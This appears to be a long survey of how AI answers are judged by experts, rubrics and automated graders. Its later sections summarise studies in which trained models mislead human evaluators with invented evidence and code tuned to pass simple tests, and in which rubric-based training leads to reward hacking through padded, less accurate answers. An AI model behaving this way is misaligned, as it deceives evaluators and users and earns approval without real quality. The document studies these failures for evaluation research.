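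Random disagreement matters less when many experts rate many answers. The six clinicians in the study of patient messages gave each system 306 quality ratings. Although they often disagreed about individual drafts, the GPT-4.1 system led Epic by 1.33 points, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 1.47.

Smaller studies can't rely on this. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared AI agents with and without added "skills" on a lung cancer research task. The two experts rated the work done with skills 0.39 points higher on average, but their ratings of the same work differed by an average of 0.67 points. Their intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters agree closely, was −0.15, so the ratings can't show whether the skills helped.

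A study with few experts should at least check whether its conclusion depends on one of them. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) includes this check. In that study, two of four audiologists scored each simulated consultation without knowing whether an AI or a person had conducted it.

### Settling disputes or keeping them

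When experts disagree, a developer can ask another expert to settle the matter, a process called adjudication. This gives each answer the single right-or-wrong mark needed to calculate accuracy and calibration error. If experts are right 82% of the time and make independent errors, a majority of three is right about 92% of the time. Asking a third expert only when the first two disagree gives the same verdicts, but takes 229 judgements per 100 answers instead of 300.

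HealthBench shows why the extra expert is necessary. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of the cases, so most disagreements are ties.

Adjudication works best when a fact can settle the dispute. In the study of patient messages, a clinician suspected that drafts for two messages had used information recorded after the patient wrote. An experienced physician checked the records and confirmed this for one message but found no evidence of it for the other. When the researchers excluded both messages, the average scores changed by no more than 0.02.

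Other disputes can't be settled by facts. The nurse in the same study often said that a reply should go to the treating physician before anyone sent it, which may reflect a nurse's responsibilities rather than a mistake. A senior doctor could overrule the nurse, but the final mark wouldn't show their disagreement, which matters to a hospital deciding who should review the drafts.

Scoring a model against a single verdict can also reward false certainty. Suppose six of ten physicians would approve an answer. One model gives a confidence of 0.6 that a physician will approve it, and another gives a confidence of 1. If adjudication turns the split into "approved", the first model gets a Brier penalty of 0.16 and the second gets none. If the models are scored against all ten votes instead, the first does better, with an average penalty of 0.24 compared with 0.40 for the second.

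Borgohain and Mariathas therefore favour keeping the individual votes, so that a benchmark can distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. But two votes are little evidence of how opinion is divided. Even if 90% of physicians would approve an answer, two chosen at random will disagree 18% of the time.

A developer can combine the two approaches by adding missing context before the experts judge, asking another expert to settle factual disputes, and collecting more votes on cases where experts still disagree. If the developer then reported results separately for agreed and disputed cases, readers would see whether a model's failures are clear mistakes or answers that many experts would accept.

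## Do fluent and confident answers win approval they have not earned?

Several experts can all approve a wrong answer, for example because a mistake is easy to overlook in well-written text. A separate fluency rating should show how much of the approval a model receives comes from its writing, but these ratings now distinguish poorly between models.

### What a fluency rating asks

To rate fluency, readers score how well a text reads, often from 1 to 5, or say whether it contains language errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid native English speakers to check pairs of answers and say whether each answer contained grammatical or spelling mistakes. They collected four verdicts on each answer.

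The readers found language errors in 0.8% to 1.4% of answers, depending on the model, and in 0.8% of the texts that people had written for the same tasks. With about 180 answers per model, the best and worst models differed by one answer. A developer would need about 5,500 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

A formula can replace the reader. Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, applied the Flesch–Kincaid formula to medical answers. It estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

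grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word gets a grade of 11.1. The formula uses only sentence length and word length, so shuffling the words in every sentence would leave the grade unchanged. GPT-5's grade depended heavily on its instructions. It averaged 16.9 when the researchers asked for a formal, scientific answer and 10.0 when they asked for simple language.

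### Writing well and judging language well

A model that writes Finnish well may still fail to spot grammatical errors in it. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models on translation and on spotting grammatical errors in 30 languages. For the grammar test, three professional linguists per language wrote sentences that test rules English doesn't have. One Finnish example uses "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand" instead of the correct "Thaimaahan", and three of five models judged it incorrectly.

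Each language had 50 correct sentences and 50 with errors. The researchers scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP counts the faulty sentences the model flagged, and TN counts the correct sentences it accepted. FP counts correct sentences it flagged, and FN counts faulty sentences it accepted. Guessing scores about 0 and perfect judgement scores 1. The best model scored 0.36, which on a balanced test means at most about 68% of its verdicts were right. Many models that translated competently did little better than chance, and their most common mistake was to accept a faulty sentence.

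Models would miss everyday errors less often than these scores suggest, because the linguists could submit a sentence only if it fooled at least two of five models, and the researchers then kept the hardest ones. Still, a model's fluent writing is poor evidence that it can check someone else's text, which matters to a company that uses a model to proofread translated drug leaflets.

### Assertive wording and missed errors

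In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed how confident the answers sounded. They gave five models hidden instructions, including one to give cautious and uncertain answers, as if the model didn't know the topic, and one to give authoritative and persuasive answers, as if it knew the topic very well. Ordinary paid raters then looked for factual errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a smaller set themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

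| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers | Raters' figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The raters reported about three times as many errors in cautious answers as in assertive ones, but the researchers found half as many errors in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

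The researchers' percentages come from small samples (they match 12 errors in 59 answers, 6 in 48 and 14 in 57), so the exact shares in the last column are uncertain. The researchers knew what they were testing and were not specialists in the topics. They probably did better because they took more care, which suggests that an ordinary reader could have found many of the errors.

Wording may also affect overall approval. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with quality scores from a separate group of raters, though raters may also find good answers more assertive. Hosking and colleagues estimated that refusing a request lowered the overall score more than any other fault, and that factual errors lowered it much less.

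Llama 2 sounded more assertive than other models of similar rated quality, which suggested that training on human preferences may make models more assertive. The models differed in too many other ways to confirm this, but Leng and colleagues later found stronger evidence for it when they showed that reward models favour confident answers.

### When approval rises and correctness does not

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback (RLHF) teaches models to win approval for wrong answers. On two tasks with known answers, they compared small models before and after this training.

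In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The researchers used 250 questions from each task.

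| Task and training reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' wrong verdicts | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After the language model was trained with the task's own reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. They put in no less effort than before, since they used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

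In the reading task, the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. It supported one wrong answer with made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programs it wrote, however, became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. These were usually simple, and the training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests. An answer can therefore win undeserved approval without being well written if it does well on what the judge checks.

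Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the study's code and found serious problems. During training on the reading task, the software cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward model received none of the passage. Because the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't check its answers, a persuasive argument was the main thing training could reward.

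Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, so the missing text was an important part of the problem. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Some problems in the programming task were also cut off, but Chandna and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain most of that result.

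An online version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They said that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because people with little time can't check a long document either.

The experiment shows what can happen when the model and the judge lack the information they need, which is a realistic risk in professional work. A doctor who compares two discharge summaries without the patient's record, for example, can't tell which one invented a lab result. The critics are right that the experiment doesn't show what ordinary training does when the model and the judge have that information. But any faults in the training don't change how the evaluators judged the answers. Given three minutes and the whole passage, they accepted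 about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers.

### Does expertise protect the judge?

The evaluators in that study knew Python well but still accepted nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs. Knowledge of the particular subject may help more than general experience.

Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)* with ontologies, structured vocabularies that scientists use to label things such as cell types and diseases. Three language models wrote definitions for recently added terms. Ontology editors scored these and the existing human definitions from 1 to 5, without knowing which were which, and could also state their confidence in each judgement.

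The human definitions averaged 4.07 overall and the best model's averaged 3.63. The gap grew with the editors' confidence (correlation 0.97) and disappeared at the lowest confidence level. Toro and colleagues conclude that less experienced editors are easier to fool with a plausible but flawed definition.

That is plausible, but the study measured the editors' confidence, not their knowledge. The correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because it is calculated from average gaps at no more than five confidence levels. Some confident editors may have recognised a published definition from an ontology they work on. The models were GPT-4 and older or smaller ones, so their mistakes may have been easier to spot than those of current models.

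The medical study by Barone and colleagues compared experts with patients. Both groups scored answers from physicians, answers from language models, and physicians' answers that a model had rewritten in simpler and warmer language. Neither group knew where an answer came from. These are some of the average scores, out of 5, for questions from an online consultation service:

| Answer | Accuracy, according to experts | Trust, according to patients |
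|---|---|---|
| Physician | 5.0 | 4.60 |
| GPT-5, asked for simple language | 3.5 | 4.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked for simple language | 1.5 | 4.75 |
| Physician's answer rewritten by GPT-5 | 3.0 | 4.95 |

Across all 13 kinds of answer to these questions, experts' accuracy scores ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while patients' trust scores stayed between 4.2 and 4.95. Patients therefore trusted answers that experts thought were wrong almost as much as those experts thought were right. Patients showed a much clearer preference for simpler and warmer language on a second set of questions, from US health institutes' websites. They gave the original answers only 2.5 for trust and the rewritten ones at least 4.5.

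The expert scores are weak evidence, however. For GPT-5's rewritten answers to the consultation questions, accuracy had a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 2.83, which is what two scores of 5 and 1 would give. Only two experts may have scored each kind of answer, and here they completely disagreed. Also, nobody asked the experts whether an answer was reassuring or the patients whether it was accurate, so part of the contrast between the two groups comes from the study's design.

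Patients had good reason to value clear language, since advice they can't understand is of little use to them. But their trust is no substitute for checking whether the advice is medically correct. Expertise probably protects judges from being swayed by fluency and confidence when it lets them check the specific claim, and much less when they have to rely on a general impression. None of these studies tested this directly by giving specialists the same wrong answer in cautious and assertive versions.

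### Controls and what they cost

The simplest control is to rate form and content separately. Hosking and colleagues paid raters £0.60 to check a pair of answers for a list of errors, twice what they paid for an overall score. But even when raters answer separate questions, one judgement can still affect another. When the researchers included answers to a different question, raters rightly marked them as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, although the facts were no less accurate. Having one group rate the writing and another check the facts would prevent a bad mark for one from affecting the other, but it requires more people, and those who check the facts will still see the prose.

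Another option is to match the style and length of the answers before anyone compares them. A language model can rewrite both in the same tone, which would also remove some of the formatting that GDPval's experts noticed in Claude's work. The rewriting may change the content, though. Barone and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning identical and found that the rewrites scored high on similarity to the originals. But they warn that this measure can miss a wrong dose, so someone would have to check the rewritten answers too.

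Developers can instead leave the answers alone and adjust for length in the analysis, much as some rubric scores include a length penalty. This adds one term to the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B) + w × d)))

Here d is how much longer A is than B, in hundreds of words, and w is the effect of length, which the developer estimates from many comparisons. If w is 0.3, an answer that is 200 words longer than an equally good rival will win about 65% of the time. The developer then ranks the models by s, which leaves out the advantage of length. This takes no extra judging time, but it can penalise an answer that is longer because it includes a necessary warning. It also assumes that every extra hundred words has the same effect. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers only until they became repetitive.

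A developer can estimate how many errors judges miss by planting known ones. Suppose the developer puts one error into each of 50 correct answers and the judges find 15, or 30%. If the same judges report errors in 6% of the model's ordinary answers, the true error rate may be about 0.06 / 0.3 = 20%. With only 50 planted errors, the detection rate could plausibly be from 17% to 43%, which puts the true error rate between 14% and 35%. The calculation assumes that judges raise no false alarms and that the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones.

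Good planted errors need experts to write them and other experts to check them. For the grammar test, Burkert and colleagues had two linguists review each sentence that a third had written, and about 17% of the sentences failed. Planting errors in both cautious and assertive answers would show how much a confident tone affects the judges, but it would double the work.

Giving judges more time and the relevant sources is the most direct solution, and usually the most expensive. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, so careful readers can evidently find them. Judging 500 answers takes 25 hours at three minutes each and 250 hours at half an hour. For specialist work, the judges may also need access to confidential records. A developer who can't afford this for every answer can give judges half an hour and all the sources for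 a random sample of 50, which adds 25 hours. Comparing their verdicts with the quick ones on the same answers gives an estimate of how often hurried judges approve answers they would otherwise reject.

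## Can written criteria and automated graders stand in for experts?

Experts who judge answers one at a time have to start again with every new model. If the experts instead write a rubric for each task, listing what a good answer needs, a developer can reuse their work. A language model, called an automated grader, then checks every new answer against the rubric.

### How a rubric becomes a score

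For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), lawyers and finance professionals wrote questions based on their own work and 10 to 30 criteria for each question. Every criterion had to test one thing, allow only a yes-or-no answer, and contain all the information needed to check it. The expert first decided how important the criterion was, then gave it a weight from −10 to 10. Negative weights are for faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

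The grader usually sees one criterion at a time and decides whether the answer meets it. A program then adds up the weights, so the grader never judges the answer as a whole. For ProfBench, Wang and colleagues did not show the grader the original task, because the criteria were meant to make sense without it.

Suppose a question about a drug has this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Does it apply to the answer? |
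|---|---|---|
| Names the right drug | +5 | Yes |
| Says how to monitor the patient | +3 | No |
| Explains the main side effects | +2 | Yes |
| Recommends too high a dose | −4 | No |

The formula that OpenAI used for HealthBench, and that Akyürek and colleagues adopted for their main results, is

score = total weight of the criteria that apply / total of the positive weights

The answer gets (5 + 2) / 10 = 7/10. If it also recommended too high a dose, it would get (7 − 4) / 10 = 3/10.

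To compare different categories of criteria, Akyürek and colleagues use another formula, which places the answer between the worst and best possible totals:

score = (total − worst total) / (best total − worst total)

Here the worst total is −4 and the best is 10, so the answer gets (7 + 4) / 14 = 11/14, or 79%. With the overdose it gets 7/14, or 50%.

Scores from the two formulas are therefore not comparable. An empty answer, which meets no criteria and contains no faults, scores zero with the first formula and 29% with the second. But the first formula is sensitive to how the criteria are worded. If the expert had given 4 points for avoiding the overdose, instead of deducting 4 for recommending it, the original answer would have scored 11/14 with the first formula, which is what the second formula gives with either wording.

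With both formulas, good points can make up for a dangerous fault. An answer that meets every positive criterion but recommends the overdose gets 6/10 with the first formula, while a safe answer that only names the right drug gets 5/10. A developer who considers an overdose unacceptable needs a separate rule. In *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a test about lung cancer, any critical safety error fails the whole answer.

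### Who writes the criteria and what counts as a pass

PRBench and ProfBench have counterparts in Chinese law and medicine. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from people seeking legal advice and new questions in the style of the judicial examination. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses cases that physicians invented or adapted from their practice.

| Test | Tasks | Who wrote the criteria | How others checked them | What a pass requires |
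|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | 1,100 in law and finance | 182 professionals | A second expert edited them, and independent experts endorsed 93.9% | No pass mark |
| ProfBench | 80 in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting | 38 specialists | Experienced reviewers approved each stage | No pass mark |
| LexRubric | 649 in Chinese law | Legal practitioners and doctoral students who had passed the bar exam | Several experts wrote criteria separately, then merged them | No pass mark |
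| ClinConsensus | 2,500 in medicine | 141 physicians | Another physician reviewed every case, and senior clinicians audited about 20% | 10 of 30 criteria, to earn any credit |

The 93.9% for PRBench is high, but its tasks average nearly 18 criteria each, so an independent expert would reject about one criterion in each rubric.

For LexRubric, the team also ran three models of different sizes to find questions on which the larger models did not score higher. Experts approved repairs to faulty criteria, and the team dropped questions that still did not separate the models. This filtering makes the test better at ranking models but may remove questions that are equally hard for large and small models. The final test has 649 of the 872 questions for which experts wrote criteria.

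Zheng and colleagues based their threshold on physicians' own performance. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians marked them. The answers met an average of 10.19 of the 30 criteria, so the researchers set the threshold at 10. An answer that meets fewer gets nothing, and otherwise

credit = (criteria met − 9) / 21

An answer that meets 10 criteria gets about 5%, and one that meets 20 gets 52%. The physicians' median answer met 9, so at least half of their answers would have earned no credit. The threshold is useful for comparing models, but it can't be the minimum for acceptable care unless at least half of these physicians' answers were unacceptable.

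The threshold does reveal when answers earn points by meeting easy criteria. Across 11 models, answers met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the case-specific criteria. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of all criteria but earned 32.9% of the possible credit.

Rubrics can also score writing and content separately. On LexRubric, GPT-5.2 earned 86% of the points for clarity and structure but only 38% of the points for legal accuracy. The best model overall, Kimi K2.6, earned 93% and 69%.

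A criterion may still require more than the user needs. One LexRubric question asks who gets paid first when a repair shop and two lenders all have claims on the same car. Chen and colleagues' example answer gives the right order and most of the reasons, but earns nothing on three criteria that require citations to particular articles of the Civil Code. The car's owner might not want those citations, though a lawyer would.

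Some developers avoid paying experts by having a language model write the criteria. The GAPS team had an AI agent derive its 1,691 criteria from a cancer guideline and the literature behind it. This is quick and gives each criterion a source, but it can favour the model that wrote the criteria. Wang and colleagues describe another test, DeepResearch Bench, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both the criteria and the reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored over 97% of the maximum, far ahead of other models.

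### HealthBench Professional and its physician baseline

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026 together with ChatGPT for Clinicians. In each of its 525 tasks, the model being tested writes the next reply in a conversation between a clinician and a model (*InclusionMed*, 2026). Physicians wrote a rubric for each task. The published score runs from 0 to 100 and includes an adjustment for length. Without this adjustment, a model could gain points by listing every conceivable test and warning, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

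OpenAI made the test hard on purpose. In about a third of the examples, doctors had deliberately looked for weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these results:

| Who wrote the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
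| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The product scored 15.3 points higher than the physicians, while GPT-5.4 alone scored 4.4 points higher than them. Most of the lead therefore came from what the product adds to the model, which may include its search of medical literature.

These results show that the product's answers to difficult questions met more of the criteria than the physicians' answers did, but not that the product makes better medical decisions. A physician writing to a colleague may leave out things they both know and lose points for it. The physicians' low scores here and in ClinConsensus suggest that rubrics describe an ideal written answer that few busy professionals would write. The length adjustment may compensate for only part of this disadvantage.

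OpenAI also chose the tasks and the scoring rules. Its models would have an advantage if the physicians whose feedback shaped them also helped write the criteria. Selecting hard cases probably has the opposite effect, because it favours conversations that are difficult for models but not necessarily for doctors. Nobody can tell from the scores which effect is larger. The tasks are public, so other researchers can at least rerun the models and write new criteria.

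OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model for free users, scored higher on the test than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, the company had not published any of these results for outside review.

An overall score can also hide how few tasks cover a particular problem. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identifies 332 conversations about mental health among the 5,000 in the original HealthBench. More than a quarter of them concern postpartum depression, while 4.5% (about 15) concern a suicidal crisis and 0.9% (about three) concern psychosis. Even a perfect score would therefore provide very little evidence of how a model responds to someone with psychosis.

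### How closely graders match experts

Researchers test a grader by having experts mark the same answers against the same criteria. The share of matching verdicts can mislead when most criteria are met, so many studies report macro F1. For the verdict "met", the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × (criteria both mark as met) / (criteria the expert marks as met + criteria the grader marks as met)

The researchers use macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Suppose an expert marks 80 of 100 criteria as met, and a useless grader marks all 100 as met. They agree on 80% of the criteria. The F1 score is 160/180 = 0.89 for "met" but zero for "not met", so macro F1 is only 0.44.

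The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI compared the original HealthBench grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians and found that it agreed with them about as much as two physicians agree with each other. Later studies had similar results.

| Test | Measure | Grader and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench, graded by o4-mini | Macro F1 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
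| ClinConsensus, graded by GPT-5.1 | Macro F1 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Cancer care | Matching verdicts | 80.1% | 84.0% |

In the largest comparison, ClinConsensus, two groups of physicians marked 11 models' answers to 250 cases, using 30 criteria for each answer, giving 82,500 pairs of decisions. Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts. It reached an average macro F1 of 0.83, higher than the physicians reached with each other. It was tested on answers from models it had not seen in training, but these were probably answers to the same cases, so it may do less well on new cases.

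The cancer figures come from *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Three clinical experts marked 108 answers about patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. Agreement was lowest on criteria about the patient's current condition and whether there was enough evidence for a decision. The grader matched the experts on 69.0% of these, about as often as the experts matched each other (69.3%).

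### Why human agreement is a modest standard

If two experts agree on 84% of verdicts, they disagree on about three criteria in a 19-criterion rubric. A grader that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other has therefore matched a fairly unreliable measurement. Human agreement also depends on how clear the criteria are. Kappa was 0.91 when other specialists repeated part of the marking for ProfBench, compared with 0.59 between experts on PRBench.

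A kappa of 0.91 corresponds to a macro F1 of roughly 0.95. The best ProfBench grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.78 after Wang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for favouring some models. The penalty explains some of the difference, but probably not most of it. Graders may therefore seem as good as experts on some tests partly because the experts on those tests disagree so much.

A grader can also agree with experts overall but be weak where mistakes do the most harm. In the cancer study, the grader was only 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points behind the experts on criteria about decisions, evidence and the patient's condition. The overall gap was 3.9 points, so most of it must come from the other two kinds of criteria, invented claims and safety. The grader matched the experts on 91% of safety verdicts, but the models usually met the safety criteria, so a grader that approved everything might have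 done nearly as well.

Experts' random mistakes partly cancel out over many answers, but an automated grader may make the same mistake every time. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the ClinConsensus criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups of physicians. These rates and its macro F1 of 0.779 against the first group imply that GPT-5.1 accepted only about 65% of the criteria those physicians marked as met, and about 8% of those they marked as not met.

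This strictness matters less for rankings, since GPT-5.1 and the trained grader agreed on two of the top three models and four of the top five. But the strictness makes the threshold of 10 criteria harder for models to reach than for the physicians whose answers set it, because physicians had marked those answers.

A grader that favours particular models can change their ranking. To measure this bias, Wang and colleagues subtracted the experts' average mark from the grader's average mark for each of three models, then took the difference between the highest and lowest results. If a grader's average is 5 points above the experts' for one model and 1 point below it for another, and the third falls in between, its bias is 6 points. Giving graders more time to reason generally brought their verdicts closer to the experts', but also increased their bias, often in favour of answers from OpenAI's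 o3.

Using several automated graders doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they may make the same mistakes. The LexRubric grader, Qwen3.6-27B, ranked 99% of model pairs in the same order as three other AI graders, but only 90% in the same order as legal experts. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the first covers 18 models, some of them very weak and therefore easy to rank, while the second covers only six. On individual criteria, the grader agreed with the experts 79.4% of the time.

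### Why a correction may fail in another field

If a grader also outputs the probability that its verdict is correct, a developer can send the verdicts with low confidence to an expert. However, graders' confidence estimates have the same weaknesses as other models' estimates.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked 13 language models to grade answers to eight kinds of task, including school mathematics, programming and summaries. The graders stated the probability that each answer was correct. Eight small open models had an average Brier score of 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.23.

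The researchers then corrected the eight small graders' probabilities in two ways. They fitted each correction either on a different kind of task or on 16 marked answers from the task in question. The table shows how often a correction made the Brier score worse.

| Correction | Fitted on a different task | Fitted on 16 answers from the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |

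Platt scaling probably transfers badly between tasks because it can raise or lower all the probabilities to match how often answers were correct in the original task. Temperature scaling only moves them towards or away from 50%, which helps with any task on which the grader is overconfident. A poor correction can do more harm to a better grader. With four newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task did harm 55% of the time.

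A developer can't confirm that a grader calibrated in one field is also calibrated in another by checking that answers are equally accurate in both. Afrin and Shihab prove this with an example. Suppose a grader gives half the answers a 0.25 probability of being correct and the other half 0.75. In one field, 25% of the first group and 75% of the second are correct, so the grader is perfectly calibrated. In another field, the percentages are reversed. Half of all answers are correct in both fields, but every probability the grader gives in the second field is off by 0.5.

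The experiment used general tasks and tested each correction on just 24 answers, so the percentages may be different in medicine or law. But the same difficulty affects graders that only say yes or no. A developer could correct GPT-5.1's strictness on ClinConsensus with the formula for unreliable marks from the section on calibration error:

true share met = (0.369 − 0.08) / (0.65 − 0.08) = 0.51

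Suppose the developer uses the same correction in a field where the true share is also 51%, but GPT-5.1 correctly marks 80% of the met criteria instead of 65%. It would mark about 45% of all criteria as met, and the correction would raise this to 64%. The corrected score would be 13 percentage points too high, while the uncorrected score would be 6 points too low.

The expert marks needed to check a grader in each new field cost much less than the rubric. LexRubric's reference answers and criteria cost about $154,000, while three experts marked six models' answers to 50 of the questions for about $221.

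## What happens when the experts' criteria become the training target?

An automated grader can check thousands of answers against experts' criteria at little cost, so developers also use rubric scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The grader then replaces the reward model.

Training a model on the experts' criteria changes what its score means. Before training, a model that mentions the right follow-up test probably knows something about the illness. But if mentioning the test earns a point, training rewards the model for doing so, and it is easier to mention the test in every answer than to work out which patients need it. Once the model has learned to do that, earning the point is weak evidence of medical knowledge. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model's reward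 rises but the quality the reward is meant to measure does not.

Training on the experts' criteria can reward bad answers for two main reasons. The grader may give credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important, so that even a perfect grader would reward a bad answer. A better grader fixes only the first problem.

### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

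Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the two causes separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of machine-generated criteria. In each field, they did one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

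A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked answers to test questions but was not used in training. The strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both medicine and science, while the weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. They then calculated

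exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the grader newly credits criteria worth 200 points and the whole panel rejects 78 points' worth, the rate is 39%.

| Training run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak grader | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
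| Science, strong grader | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points in medicine with the weak grader.

The 65% rate covers only new credit, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the model's score was false. The rate can also rise because real improvement slows down while the grader's random errors continue. But the model trained with the weak grader did get worse on an outside test, HealthBench, where its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong grader, the model finished at 31.6%.

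The panel can also be wrong. Its unanimous verdicts had a macro F1 of about 0.80 against experts' marks on a separate set of answers, which is close to the level of agreement between experts on PRBench.

GPT-5.4 classified 53,447 cases in which a grader wrongly gave credit. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader inferred something that wasn't in the answer, and in the rest it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions.

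### Better with the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the original model with the one trained on medical questions using the strong grader. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
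|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long. They covered more, but they contained more mistakes and more material nobody had asked for.

The size of this reversal may depend on the judges' instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is sensible in medicine, but it favours the original model's style. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several trained models with the original, first under the same instructions and then under a second set. One model's win rate rose from 20.7% under the first set to 88.6% under the second. The model trained on ordinary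 rubric scores was not retested, so it is unclear how much of the reversal would remain under the second set.

The result can also depend on which model judges the answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used two language models to compare answers to science questions from before and after rubric training, without showing them a rubric. Excluding ties, one judge preferred the original model's answer 1.2% of the time, and the other preferred it 90.3% of the time. In medicine, both judges preferred the original model.

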